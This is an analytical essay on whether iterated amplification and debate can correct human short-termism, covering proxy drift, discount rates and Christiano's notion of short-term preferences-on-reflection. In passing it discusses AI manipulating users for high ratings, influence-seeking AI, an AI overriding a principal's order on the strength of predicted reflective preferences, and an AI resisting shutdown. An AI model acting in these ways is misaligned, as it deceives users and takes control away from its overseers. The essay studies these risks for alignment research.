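# Can amplification and debate correct the short-termism of the people they serve?

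## How measurable goals, short-termism and oversight are connected

Iterated amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. In both, a person reaches a judgment with AI help, and developers then train the AI on that judgment. The inventors hope the AI will act on what people would conclude after careful thought rather than on their first reaction.

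The hope bears on *short-termism*, a familiar fault of companies, governments and individuals. It means choosing near-term gains that lead to larger losses later, by some stated standard. More careful thought would clearly prevent some of it. But some short-term choices reflect what the people in charge really want, and others are made because rivals punish anyone who waits. It is far from obvious that an AI faithful to careful human judgment would choose differently in those cases.

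### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent both methods, described how AI could worsen this fault in his LessWrong post *What failure looks like* (2019). Part I concerns the gap between what people can measure and what they care about. Someone who wants a voter named Bob to choose Alice can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants cannot rely on such trial and error, because no quick signal shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well.

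Easy-to-measure goals already have an advantage over hard-to-measure ones. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen it, because it lets people search an enormous number of strategies for the ones that score well. People will try to direct this search with *proxies*, which are measurable quantities pursued in place of the goals they should indicate. This works for a while. Profit, for example, is some guide to the value a company delivers to its customers. Under strong enough optimisation, profit stops tracking that value, and the remaining ways to raise profit are mostly manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.

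People notice when proxies fail, improve them and forbid the worst abuses. As the world grows more complicated, though, this repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning. People then rely on more trial and error, which again optimizes for something easy to measure, and human intentions gradually lose their influence over society's direction. Christiano expects no clear moment of alarm. In his account, people really do get richer for a while, thoughtful observers disagree about whether things are going well, and a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. *Drift* here means this gradual movement of a system or society away from what people want and toward proxies for it.

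Drift can happen without AI. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a crime-tracking system used by US police departments that affects officers' pay and promotion. One year, the reported crime rate in New York was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the fall was about 40 percent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are more useful as an illustration of drift than as a measurement of it.

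The techniques that worry Christiano work for goals that people can measure easily "over short time periods". Trial and error depends on results, and results that take a decade to arrive are nearly useless for it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a public transit system. New data on the system's long-term health arrive with a ten-year delay, so whoever trains an AI to judge designs will be tempted to use a quicker measure. The paper also mentions user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. An AI that maximises it may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Some near-term outcomes are hard to measure, such as whether Bob has understood the election, but in practice what is measurable and what is near-term overlap a great deal.

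Suppose a company can launch a feature that earns 100 immediately but loses 150 ten years later because trust has fallen, or hold it back and get 0. If gains and losses count the same whenever they occur, launching is a short-term error, though whether a loss ten years away should count in full is disputed. An AI that the company trains on this quarter's revenue would launch the feature, because its data would include the 100 but not the 150.

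Not everyone finds the story likely. *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* begins its objections with the example of George Dantzig, who invented a fast method for solving a large class of optimisation problems in the late 1940s and then used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and chose a common-sense diet. His experience suggests that people with a powerful new optimiser notice when its output is absurd. But Dantzig could see immediately what was wrong with his plans. The 150 in lost trust is harder to notice because the launch looks fine on every measure available this year.

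### Who causes the drift

Suppose the company's AI launches the feature, and ten years later the trust is gone. The remedy depends on where the fault lay.

Part II of Christiano's post deals with the possibility that the AI had the wrong goal. Training might produce systems that seek influence, and such systems would score well in training because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. In that case, it would hardly matter what the company wanted.

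Or perhaps the *overseer* could not check the plan's full effects. The overseer is the person who evaluates an AI system's behaviour in training or use, with or without AI helpers. The overseer read the launch plan and saw the revenue but could not see the lost trust. Most of Part I fits this description. In the discussion under the post, Christiano says that specifying goals is the only problem in Part I. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he describes the most likely danger as a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. Amplification and debate address this weakness by helping overseers evaluate what they could not evaluate alone.

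The short-termism may also come from the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI acts. The principal may have wanted the 100 and not minded the 150, in which case the AI and the overseer both did their jobs. Christiano mostly sets this possibility aside. His story describes what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, that is, to build AI that tries to do what they want. He does add that machine learning will amplify institutions that already favour measurable goals, and institutions have principals. In a footnote, Clarke worries that the Part I story could happen even with a satisfactory solution to intent alignment, but leaves the matter for another time. This case is hard for amplification and debate because better oversight makes an AI more faithful to its principal, even when the principal is the source of the problem.

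### The methods in outline

*Amplification* lets a person answer a hard question by splitting it among many AI assistants. For example, to decide which of two transit designs is better, the person has assistants compare the designs' usefulness and cost and search each for risks, then combines their answers into a verdict. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M), for a model M, as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. The division of labour can be quite wasteful, because Christiano and colleagues require only that a person coordinating several copies of the AI does somewhat better than one copy alone.

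In the training step that follows, called *distillation*, developers train a faster AI to reproduce the amplified person's answers. That AI becomes the assistant in the next round. At first the assistant answers at random and the person does all the work. The AI learns the simple answers, the person uses those to give slightly better ones, and the AI then learns the better ones. If all goes well, the result approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. Christiano and colleagues got this loop to work on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. They used a hard-coded algorithm in place of the human, so the experiments didn't test whether people can divide up real questions.

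*HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised version of the same process. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build such a machine, but Christiano values HCH as his best definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he concedes that it has plenty of problems. In his best case, practical approximations would match that judgment, at least when the human is "suitably prudent and wise".

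*Debate* uses two opposing AI systems instead of a cooperative team. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that each system state an answer to a question and that the two then take turns making short statements. A human *judge* decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, and one side's win is the other's loss. In one example, a system recommends Bali for a holiday, its opponent objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the first system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of any of this beforehand. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

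### Four causes of a short-term choice

The company that launches its feature may not know about the 150. Amplification and debate are best suited to this cause, *missing foresight*. An assistant asked to list risks might find the lost trust, and a debater arguing against the launch would have good reason to mention it. Either could still get the forecast wrong, and nobody would find out for ten years.

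Alternatively, the company knows, plans to hold the feature back, and then launches on the day because 100 right now is hard to refuse. *Present bias* is the extra weight people give to the immediate moment, and a sign of it is that they reverse earlier plans without having learned anything new. The same board might favour holding back when asked in January and launching when asked in June. Giving it more assistants in June could then produce better arguments for the launch.

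A board with *settled priorities*, by contrast, knows about the 150 and gives the same answer in January and June. It launches because it puts little weight on what happens in ten years, or on the people it will happen to, perhaps customers or whoever owns the shares by then. By definition, such priorities stay the same when the board is fully informed and consistent. Christiano and colleagues come close to this point in their transit example, where one branch concerns how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. Research can answer two of the questions there, on interest rates and on the returns from other uses of the money. No forecast will settle the last item, "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences", because the answer depends on somebody's preferences.

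In the case of *competitive pressure*, the board would rather hold the feature back, but a rival is about to launch something similar, and the company would lose too many customers if it alone waited. More thought might only confirm that the board has no way out. The states that slow down in Christiano's story are in this position, and Clarke counts such collective action problems among the mechanisms that could make the drift permanent.

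Real decisions mix these causes, which are hard to tell apart from outside because each leads the board to launch the feature. Changing the conditions can sometimes separate them. If the board would still launch even if it saw the 150, decided a year ahead, and had a promise that every rival would hold back too, its priorities are the likely reason. Reflection is unlikely to work equally well on all four causes.

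### Two rival answers

One view is that people would find on reflection that they want the long-term option, because few people adopt a proxy for its own sake. The company wanted customers who were glad to use its product, and it used revenue to keep track of that. Christiano and colleagues similarly describe a mismatch between proxies and "our real preferences". People also regret many of their short-term choices, which suggests that those choices did not express what they wanted. On this view, with time, forecasts and an opponent who points out the hidden harm, they will hold the feature back. Carl Shulman, in a comment on Christiano's post, is similarly hopeful about society as a whole. He expects that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and would together largely reverse things like click-maximising manipulation on Facebook. That would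 require the people who profit from the clicks to want the reversal, or everyone else to be able to impose it on them.

The opposing view is that the process inherits the priorities of whoever it consults. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that amplification has no external measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the human combines the partial answers, which usually takes value judgments as well as facts. HCH contains only Hugh and copies of Hugh, so if Hugh cares little about year ten, a million copies may learn far more about it and still care no more than he does. In a debate, a promise of the 100 beats a warning about the 150 if the judge gives the 100 more weight. On this view, Christiano's proviso about a prudent and wise human looks like an admission that the human must already take the long view at the start.

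Both views rest on an unproven assumption. The hopeful view assumes that people who thought for longer would tend to move toward the long-term option, not merely get better at defending their starting position. The sceptical view assumes that priorities are fixed before the thinking starts, yet people often work out what they care about by arguing over it. Irving and colleagues ask whether judges using their own method will be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments". They suggest picking a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and testing whether longer debates change the amount of bias. The two views can agree about a board that has never heard of the 150, but they disagree about a board that has studied the 150 closely and would still take the 100.

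## When favouring the near term is an error

Whether the board is wrong to take the 100 depends partly on how much it cares about year ten. Economists express this as a *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which a person reduces the value of later outcomes. In this section, a choice counts as short-termist if it conflicts with the board's own weighting of earlier and later outcomes, until we turn to whether that weighting can itself be mistaken.

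The 100 and the 150 also need a unit. If they are sums of money, even a perfectly patient company may have reason to discount. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the philosopher and economist Ramsey (1928) points out that anyone who can lend at interest must value 1 now the same as 1 plus the interest in a year, since they can exchange one for the other. A company that invested its 100 at 10 percent would have about 259 after ten years, enough to cover the 150 with money left over, so launching would be profitable. From here on, therefore, the numbers measure how good or bad the outcomes are for whoever experiences them, which economists call *utility*. The question is whether the date alone should change their weight.

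### A constant rate

*Exponential discounting* removes the same proportion of value in every year of waiting. At a yearly rate $r$, an outcome $t$ years away has the weight

$$D(t) = \frac{1}{(1+r)^t}$$

At 3 percent, the loss of 150 in year ten is worth about 111.6 today, which is more than 100, so the board holds the feature back. At 10 percent, the same loss is worth about 57.8, and the board launches. The two options are equal when $(1+r)^{10} = 1.5$, which gives a rate of about 4.1 percent. Small differences in the rate matter more as the delay grows. Over a century, discounting at 3 percent a year divides the value of an outcome by about 19, and discounting at 10 percent divides it by nearly 14,000.

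Many economists treat this formula as the rational way to discount. The philosopher Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, traces how that happened. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the model in 1937, denied that it had anything to do with welfare. Robert Strotz made the case for it in 1955, when he argued that only a constant rate guarantees that people will still want to carry out their plans when the time comes. At a constant rate, delaying both the gain and the loss by a year reduces their value in the same proportion, so their ranking cannot change.

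### Plans that reverse

Present bias needs a different formula. The simplest is *quasi-hyperbolic* or *beta-delta* discounting:

$$D(0) = 1, \qquad D(t) = \beta\,\delta^t \ \text{ for } t \geq 1, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

Here $\delta$ is the ordinary yearly discount factor, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is an extra reduction applied once to everything that is not immediate. The table compares a board that has a $\beta$ of 0.6 and a 3 percent discount rate with two boards that have no present bias. Each board considers a launch today and then a launch one year from now. In both cases, the loss comes ten years after the launch.

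| Board | Launch today: gain against loss | Choice | Launch in a year: gain against loss | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 100 against 111.6 | Hold | 97.1 against 108.4 | Hold |
| 10 percent | 100 against 57.8 | Launch | 90.9 against 52.6 | Launch |
| 3 percent with $\beta$ = 0.6 | 100 against 67.0 | Launch | 58.3 against 65.0 | Hold |

When the present-biased board plans a year ahead, $\beta$ reduces the gain and the loss by the same factor, so the board plans exactly as the patient 3 percent board does. On launch day, $\beta$ reduces only the 150, because the 100 is immediate.

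*Rationality and Time* (Parfit 1984) quotes David Hume describing the same pattern in himself. A year in advance, Hume always resolved to choose the greater good, but as the moment came closer he was drawn to whatever was near. In a smaller example from Parfit, someone decides to rip a plaster off their leg in five minutes, but when the time comes, eases it off hair by hair. Whole communities could also reverse their preferences. Ramsey noted that if people discounted the next fifty years more steeply than the years after that, they would weigh 2000 against 2050 differently from the people alive in 2000.

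However, the last row of the table does not describe a reversal. Today, a board can prefer to launch now and to hold back next year, and then hold back when next year comes. Its preference reverses only if it reapplies the formula from each new date. Callender stresses this distinction because most experiments question people only once, and in the few that questioned them twice, many of those who looked inconsistent had not gone back on a plan.

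### What information and consistency can correct

Suppose the 3 percent board doesn't know about the loss of 150. It compares a gain of 100 with a loss of 0, launches the feature, and ends up 11.6 worse off by its own weighting. Telling the board about the loss is enough to correct this error, because its own weighting then favours holding the feature back.

Giving the same information to the 10 percent board does not change its decision, because 57.8 is still less than 100. The board would hold back if it learned that the loss in year ten would be 260, or that a loss of 150 would arrive within four years. But it would still be discounting at 10 percent, and a forecast cannot show that this rate is wrong.

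The board that reverses its plans already has the facts, but its plan and its decision conflict. It could resolve the conflict by dropping its special treatment of the present and holding back, or by giving up the plan. The 10 percent board launches today and plans to launch next year, which is consistent. As Callender observes, the only virtue exponential discounters are sure to have is that they stick to their plans, and those plans may be ruinous.

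Siding with the plan therefore requires a further reason. The usual one is that people who reverse their preferences can be exploited, since a trader who knew when the board would change its mind could charge it for switching back and forth. Callender doubts that this proves much, because such traders are rare and people often change their minds for good reasons. Someone who buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems odd rather than admirably rational. Regret is a better reason. Hume called his own weakness an infirmity that he might very much regret, and a board that feels the same about its June decisions has accepted the plan as its standard. If the board feels no regret, the case for correcting it is much weaker.

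### Whether impatience is a defect of reason

Several philosophers would say the 10 percent board is making a mistake, even though it is informed, consistent and free of regret. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that a person's feelings next year should matter to them as much as their feelings in the next minute, if they could be equally sure of both. John Rawls, whom Callender also quotes, denied that a "mere difference of location in time" is a rational ground for caring more or less about something.

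Both allow discounting for uncertainty. If there were a 40 percent chance that the lost trust would never do any harm, the expected loss would be 90, and even a perfectly patient board would launch. But both reject *pure time preference*, the discounting that remains after accounting for uncertainty and all other effects of waiting. Mogensen writes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

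Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. If he was right about the cause, picturing year ten more vividly should lower the board's discount rate, and reflection would help after all. But he made the remark in passing, while setting out the assumptions of a model of national saving. He had also discounted the future himself in an earlier after-dinner talk, telling friends that the eventual death of everything had a present value of "almost nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* quote the talk but leave open whether he later changed his mind or was only being more formal in print.

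Parfit imagines a man called Proximus, who knows the facts, thinks clearly and cares less about his further future simply because it is further away. He might accept ten hours of pain next year to escape one hour today, and he would not regret it. The obvious objection is that later pain hurts just as much. Parfit thinks this is an excellent objection, but he argues that anyone who equates rationality with self-interest cannot use it, because other people's pain also hurts just as much. If they may take into account *who* suffers, Proximus can ask why he may not take into account *when*. Sidgwick (1907) had already put a similar challenge to the egoist in *The Methods of Ethics*: he must explain why his own future feelings should concern him more than other people's feelings do.

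Most people also care whether a pain is past or future. Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, which a drug has made him forget, or will have one hour of it later today. He would much rather the ten hours were behind him, and he expects most people to agree. If that preference is reasonable, it is harder to explain why it should be unreasonable to care whether a pain is near or far. Prisoners dread torture that they cannot prevent and do not regard it as equivalent to torture that is already over, so the fact that nobody can change the past does not explain the preference. Parfit makes a weaker claim than Rawls does. He concludes only that caring less about the further future *may* be irrational, and that nobody can be sure until they have settled why it would be.

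The opposing view, which goes back to Hume, is that reason can correct beliefs about the world and perhaps inconsistencies, but cannot settle what people should care about. Hume accepted that people may, without any failure of reason, prefer what they admit is worse for them. On this view, there is nothing left to correct in the 10 percent board, which cares less about later outcomes.

Callender does not go quite so far, but he doubts that time can be separated from what it brings. When he was young, he never filled his car's tank because the car was so unreliable that he did not expect it to last. Ageing and death give people similar reasons to discount, and he suspects that once all such reasons are set aside, the remaining preferences are those of an observer outside time, not of any human being. He also accepts an argument from cases where reason favours neither option. Someone with a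 free choice between opera tickets for this month and next may choose this month for no reason, and few people would call that irrational. This argument does little to defend the board, because the opera-goer gives up nothing by going early, whereas the board accepts a loss of 150 for a gain of 100.

In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene grants Callender that discounting need not be exponential if it is rational at all, but replies that the rational standard is not to discount for time at all. In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) says the best defence of discounting is that the ties between a person's present and later selves weaken, so there is less of that person around to enjoy their distant future. He argues that the standard version of this defence supports only a kind of discounting that leaves people open to exploitation.

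Nobody in this dispute has identified a false belief or a contradiction in the 10 percent board's views. Its critics therefore need a standard of reason that requires more than information and consistency, and they mostly support that standard with examples. Proximus makes it look compelling, but he is an extreme case. If an hour of pain counts the same whenever it happens, his choice implies a discount rate of at least 900 percent a year. Someone who discounts at 10 percent is much less obviously irrational.

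### Who bears the later loss

The argument so far does not depend on who loses the 150, but the complaint against the board does. If the board's own members bear the loss, they are being impatient about their own future, and the complaint is that they are imprudent. If customers or later shareholders bear it, the complaint is that the board is unfair to other people. Philosophers who condemn pure time preference have different cases in mind. Sidgwick's remark is about one person's feelings at different times, while Ramsey was writing about a community that lasts forever, where the people who save and the people who benefit may belong to different generations.

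The two attitudes can lead to the same choice. A board that does not discount for time but gives its customers' losses only 0.386 of the weight of its own gains would also value the 150 at about 57.8 and launch. The two boards would choose differently if the customers' loss came next year. The impatient board would then value it at 136.4 and hold back, while the board that cares little about customers would still value it at 57.8 and launch. Much of what looks like impatience in companies and governments could be indifference of this kind, because the people who bear the later losses are often not the people who decide.

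Ahmed defends discounting on the grounds that a person's ties to their own later self weaken, but this doesn't excuse what the board does to others. The chance that the company will close doesn't excuse it either. A 4 percent chance of closing each year would reduce the expected value of a loss that only the company could suffer to about 100, but customers who had been harmed would be no better off if the company closed.

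Indifference to others may be especially hard to argue away. Sidgwick thought that if an egoist says only that his own happiness is his ultimate end, no argument can force him to care about everyone's happiness. If the egoist also claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, one can reply that other people's happiness must be just as good. Even if he doesn't claim this, Sidgwick allows that an appeal to his sympathies may still move him.

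Some partiality may also be legitimate. Mogensen suggests that philosophers' agreement on a zero rate may come from overlooking *agent-relative reasons*, which a person has because of their own position or relationships, as a parent has special reason to help their own child. If people may care more about those close to them, they might be allowed to give less weight to remote generations. Mogensen discusses an objection from Parfit that such reasons do not justify discounting grave harms. Even if special ties justify some discounting, they would be a poor excuse for the launch if it benefited the company and harmed the people the company had misled.

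### Asking an idealised self

We could also look for a mistake in the 10 percent board by asking what it would want if it could think better. On an *ideal-advisor theory*, a person's good is whatever a better-informed, clearer-thinking version of that person would want for them. The theory explains how people can be wrong about their own good without assuming that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes. It also resembles the standard Christiano hoped to capture with HCH.

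The theory works well when the board's goals are settled and the board only lacks facts. It is harder to apply when the members have conflicting desires, because they could know everything about the world and still not know which desire should give way. The theory must then specify how to improve the board, and different reasonable specifications can lead to different advice. One advisor learns every fact about the launch, keeps the 10 percent rate and recommends going ahead. Another learns the same facts but also imagines year ten vividly. If Ramsey's diagnosis is right, the second advisor's rate falls, perhaps below 4.1 percent, and that advisor recommends holding back.

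Another candidate is a board looking back after the ten years. It would probably advise against the launch, since the 100 is long gone and the 150 has just arrived. But hindsight is also biased, because people tend to care less about pleasures once they are over. Callender describes someone who discounts steeply, spends a fortune in one wild weekend and regrets everything on Monday morning. It is not clear why that regret should count for more than what the person wanted on Friday.

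If the board chooses its own method of reflection, its members may disagree about that too, or choose badly, for instance by picking a method that stops before the uncomfortable facts come up. Asking which method an improved board would choose doesn't solve the problem, because someone must first decide what counts as an improvement. It also isn't enough that people who have gone through a method approve of it. Persuasion that made the board care only about revenge would probably leave it grateful for the persuasion. Longer reflection and more checking might catch such errors, but one can always ask for more of either, and the theory offers no obvious place to stop. One can pick a method because it favours the long term, but then the method is no longer independent support for favouring the long term.

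Some methods are still better than others. Under almost any sensible method, the 3 percent board would learn about the 150 and hold back. Different methods might also converge on one answer for the 10 percent board, which depends partly on how people change when they think. If they don't converge, there is no neutral way to decide which answer is the board's real view.

*Humans are not agents*, a post about AI control, describes a person who does not want to live past a hundred but who, every year, wants to live until the next one. If that yearly wish never fades, acting on it each time means living forever. The person has no settled view about which preference should win. They will soon meet one of two philosophers, one who would advise them to follow the long-term preference and one who would advise the short-term one, and whichever they meet first will persuade them for good. Whoever arranges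 the meeting therefore decides what the person will want on reflection, and the post adds that an AI that helps people while learning their preferences would often be in this position. The example assumes that the first conversation settles the matter. Real people may be less easily fixed, but even a weaker effect of order would give some power to whoever chooses the order.

### Choosing for a later self

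If the board's values are going to change, even an advisor with complete information would have to decide whether to apply its present or future values. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2017) addresses this problem. In one example, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension scheme this month and receive a £6,000 trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then. In another, Fernando can make a binding promise that a tenth of his pension payments will go to effective charities. He wants to do so, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If Fernando changes his mind at retirement, the reason may be a change in his values rather than present bias, and it is not obvious that his younger self should overrule him.

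Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of the judgments of a person's different selves. In the running case, today's 10 percent board values the launch at 100 minus 57.8, or about 42. If the board of year ten counts only the 150 it has just lost, launching has a higher average than not launching only when today's board gets more than about 78 percent of the weight. If the later board also gives the company credit for the 100 it once earned, the threshold falls to about 54 percent. The calculation assumes that the two boards' values can be measured on one scale, which Pettigrew treats as a separate problem. Someone must also set the weights, and today's board has an obvious interest in doing so.

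The decision may also change the values by which people later judge it. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between training for the police and a job as a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her better now, because she would find the police too restrictive. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their work, and that if she joined the police she would come to value conformity more and would not feel frustrated. A board that launches its feature could similarly grow used to judging itself by quick revenue. In ten years it might not regret the lost trust, but that would be poor evidence that the launch had been right.

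## Which preferences an overseen AI is meant to serve

Developers who train an AI to work for the board must choose which version of the board's wishes it should follow, since the board may say one thing today and another after a month of study. Christiano has long held that the AI should serve people's "short-term" preferences, but he doesn't use the term to mean short-termist ones, and his meaning has changed over the years. In this section, a choice is short-termist if it brings near-term gains that the principal, after reflection, would judge too small to justify the later losses.

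### Serving the next step

Christiano introduced *act-based agents* in *Act based agents*, a post on the website Arbital. An act-based agent helps with whatever its user is trying to do now and does not pursue a grand goal of its own. It serves the user's short-term *instrumental* preferences, which are preferences for things that are useful as steps toward something else. Christiano lists three designs. An imitation learner does what the user would tell it to do, an approval-directed agent does what the user would most approve of, and a narrow value learner does what the user would prefer it to do. A narrow value learner might work out that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone.

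The appeal of this modest aim is safety. An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that its user would not approve of being killed. Even if it somewhat misunderstood the user, it would ask what to do and avoid manipulation, and Christiano expects this to lead to good results eventually. In a comment on Arbital, he reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that an AI might model people as maximising some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and kill its users because that scored highest. Christiano replies that a human would see this as a comically bad prediction of what people want.

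But the 10 percent board would approve the launch, and so would a board that had never heard of the 150, so predicting approval would not be comically bad. Asking the user first prevents disasters that the user would recognise, but these boards would tell the AI to go ahead.

Christiano acknowledges that act-based agents "only have as much foresight as the user", so they behave wisely only if the user is wise. He thinks this requirement may be realistic, because users can get help from other AI systems and delegate decisions to people they trust, such as engineers at Google. Users could also take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds.

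All of this could help the board discover the lost trust. It would not directly make the board care more about year ten, although a more patient delegate might decide differently. The board would also have to understand the case for waiting, because in Christiano's scheme the AI takes no action unless people can see how it serves their goals. He intended the arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than today, but a decision made in the meantime can cause harm after the arrangement has ended.

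### From what people say to what they would say

The later formulation comes from the comments under Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post about whether people with aligned AI could gain long-term influence as effectively as an AI with other goals. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, doubted that an AI confined to its user's short-term preferences could keep up. He suspected Christiano of using "short-term preferences" very narrowly when arguing that the AI was safe and much more broadly when arguing that it could compete.

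Christiano answered that the three designs were candidates for the distillation step, and that he did not intend them to exceed the overseer's abilities. The AI that people finally use would learn from an even smarter AI. He distinguished *preferences-as-elicited*, which a person expresses when asked, without time, help or argument, from *preferences-on-reflection*, which the person would have after thinking it through. He thought the AI should serve *short-term preferences-on-reflection*, or what the person would want to happen in the near term if they had thought about it for a long time.

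He argues for this reading with the case of a company owner who wants to stay in control but, in a complicated world, may be unable to tell whether they still are. An AI that served only the owner's impression could satisfy them by making it look as if they were in control. The wish makes sense only if it refers to what the owner would count as control if they understood the situation.

Wei Dai later recorded the change in meaning in his *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, where IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification. "Act-based" used to describe an AI that tries to act much as a human would. By the time he wrote, most people used it for an AI designed to satisfy short-term preferences-on-reflection. The two kinds of AI would act differently if the 3 percent board had not heard of the 150 but the AI had. An AI that imitates the board would launch the feature, because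 the board would, while one that serves the board's preferences-on-reflection would hold it back.

### Six meanings of "short-term"

The exchange left other readers confused. A commenter called riceissa listed six ways preferences could be short or long and asked Christiano which he meant. The table gives the list and Christiano's answers.

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
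| Time horizon | The preference is about the near future | The preference is about the distant future | Short |
| Act or goal | The AI chooses the next action by the person's estimate of its value | The AI pursues an open-ended goal | Short |
| Amount of reflection | The person as they are now | The person after much more thought | Long |
| Depth of search | The AI misses important consequences | The AI finds them | A separate matter |
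| De dicto or de re | The AI aims at "what the person wants", whatever that is | The AI aims at the particular thing the person wants | A separate matter |
| Understandable or evaluable | The person can follow the reasons without AI help | The person can check the reasons by a procedure that uses AI help | Neither |

"Short-term" therefore refers to the time horizon and to choosing one act at a time, while "on reflection" refers to the amount of thought. Depth of search concerns how well the AI satisfies a preference, whatever that preference is. An AI that overlooked the lost trust would serve the patient board badly even though it was trying to satisfy the right preference.

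Philosophers distinguish two readings of a phrase such as "what the person wants", *de dicto* and *de re*. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano illustrates them with an AI that buys apples for someone who turns out not to want apples. The AI was trying to do what the person wanted in the de dicto sense, but not in the de re sense, because it was trying to buy apples and the person didn't want them. Christiano uses the de dicto reading, so he calls this AI aligned, and he adds that an aligned AI can make moral and psychological errors. By this definition, an aligned AI could still launch the feature because it had misjudged what the board would want on reflection.

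The last row of the table is relevant to amplification. Board members could understand without help that misled customers leave. But if the forecast of lost trust combined thousands of smaller estimates, they might not be able to understand it themselves, only to evaluate it with AI assistants checking the parts. Christiano hypothesizes that "humans with AI help" is a reasonable way to capture people's preferences-on-reflection. He does not define those preferences as whatever people with AI help conclude, so amplification could get them wrong.

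### The junk-food objection

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the answer on time horizon. People like the taste of candy and junk food even on reflection, and they avoid them because of longer-term concerns. An AI that served only preferences about the near future would ignore those concerns and conclude that people want candy. Stretching "short-term" to a hundred years would solve this, but the AI would then ignore concerns about anything later. Demski suggested that "short" should refer only to the difference between acts and goals.

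Christiano replied that he saw no difference between the two. He meant preferences about what happens soon, but people rank near-term options largely by their consequences "further in the future". He rarely thought about cases where people value the near future for its own sake. His usual examples were control, knowledge and resources, which people want for what they make possible later.

On Arbital, Christiano uses chess to show how preferences range from narrow to broad. A player can have preferences about the next move, keeping a bishop, winning, and living a fulfilling life. The wish to castle concerns only the next move, but the player has it because castling improves their chances in the rest of the game. Similarly, someone can decide against candy at lunch because of their health in twenty years.

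The difference is easy to write down. Let $u_0$ be the immediate value of an option and $u_t$ its value $t$ years later. The AI in Demski's objection ranks options by $u_0$ alone. Christiano's answer amounts to ranking them by

$$V = u_0 + \sum_{t \geq 1} D^{*}(t)\,u_t$$

where $D^{*}(t)$ is the weight that the principal would give to year $t$ after reflection.

An AI that looked only at $u_0$ would compare 100 with 0 and launch the feature for every board, however patient. An AI that used Christiano's ranking would not launch it for the 3 percent board, but would launch it for a 10 percent board that kept its discount rate after reflection. For the present-biased board, the decision would depend on whether reflection removes the extra weight on the present. Launching is worth −11.6 to that board if it does and 33 if it doesn't.

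So the AI has no time horizon of its own and uses the one that the principal would have after reflecting. This answers Demski, but it does not guarantee that the horizon will be long. In the same discussion, Christiano says he worries about people "not understanding or caring about the long-term future", and about AI giving them new opportunities to damage it. If people would still neglect the long-term future after reflecting, an AI that ranks options by their considered preferences will neglect it too.

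The junk-food example also assumes that choosing candy is a mistake. Research on self-control often makes a similar assumption, that choosing food for pleasure violates a person's long-term goals. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) tested this assumption and found that most consumers did not see such a choice as a failure of self-control. An AI that kept candy from these people might be imposing someone else's goals on them. But the consumers' answers are themselves preferences-as-elicited, and some might have judged differently after more thought.

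### When the board disagrees with its reflecting self

If reflection would change people's minds, an AI that follows the preferences they would have afterward will sometimes displease them now. riceissa thought this would happen often, since the point of reflection is to change one's mind. If the present-biased board orders a launch and its AI predicts that the board would hold back after reflection, refusing the order might serve the board's considered preference, but it would also take the decision away from the board.

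In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano calls an AI *corrigible* if it helps people correct its mistakes, stay informed and keep effective control over AI. He argues that an AI that serves people's short-term preferences will be corrigible, because people want these things. For example, it will turn off when the overseer presses the off button, because the overseer prefers that.

Wei Dai saw a difficulty with taking "preferences" to mean preferences-on-reflection. The AI might resist being switched off because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that these preferences might favour an AI that is not corrigible, but said it may be sensible to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a safeguard.

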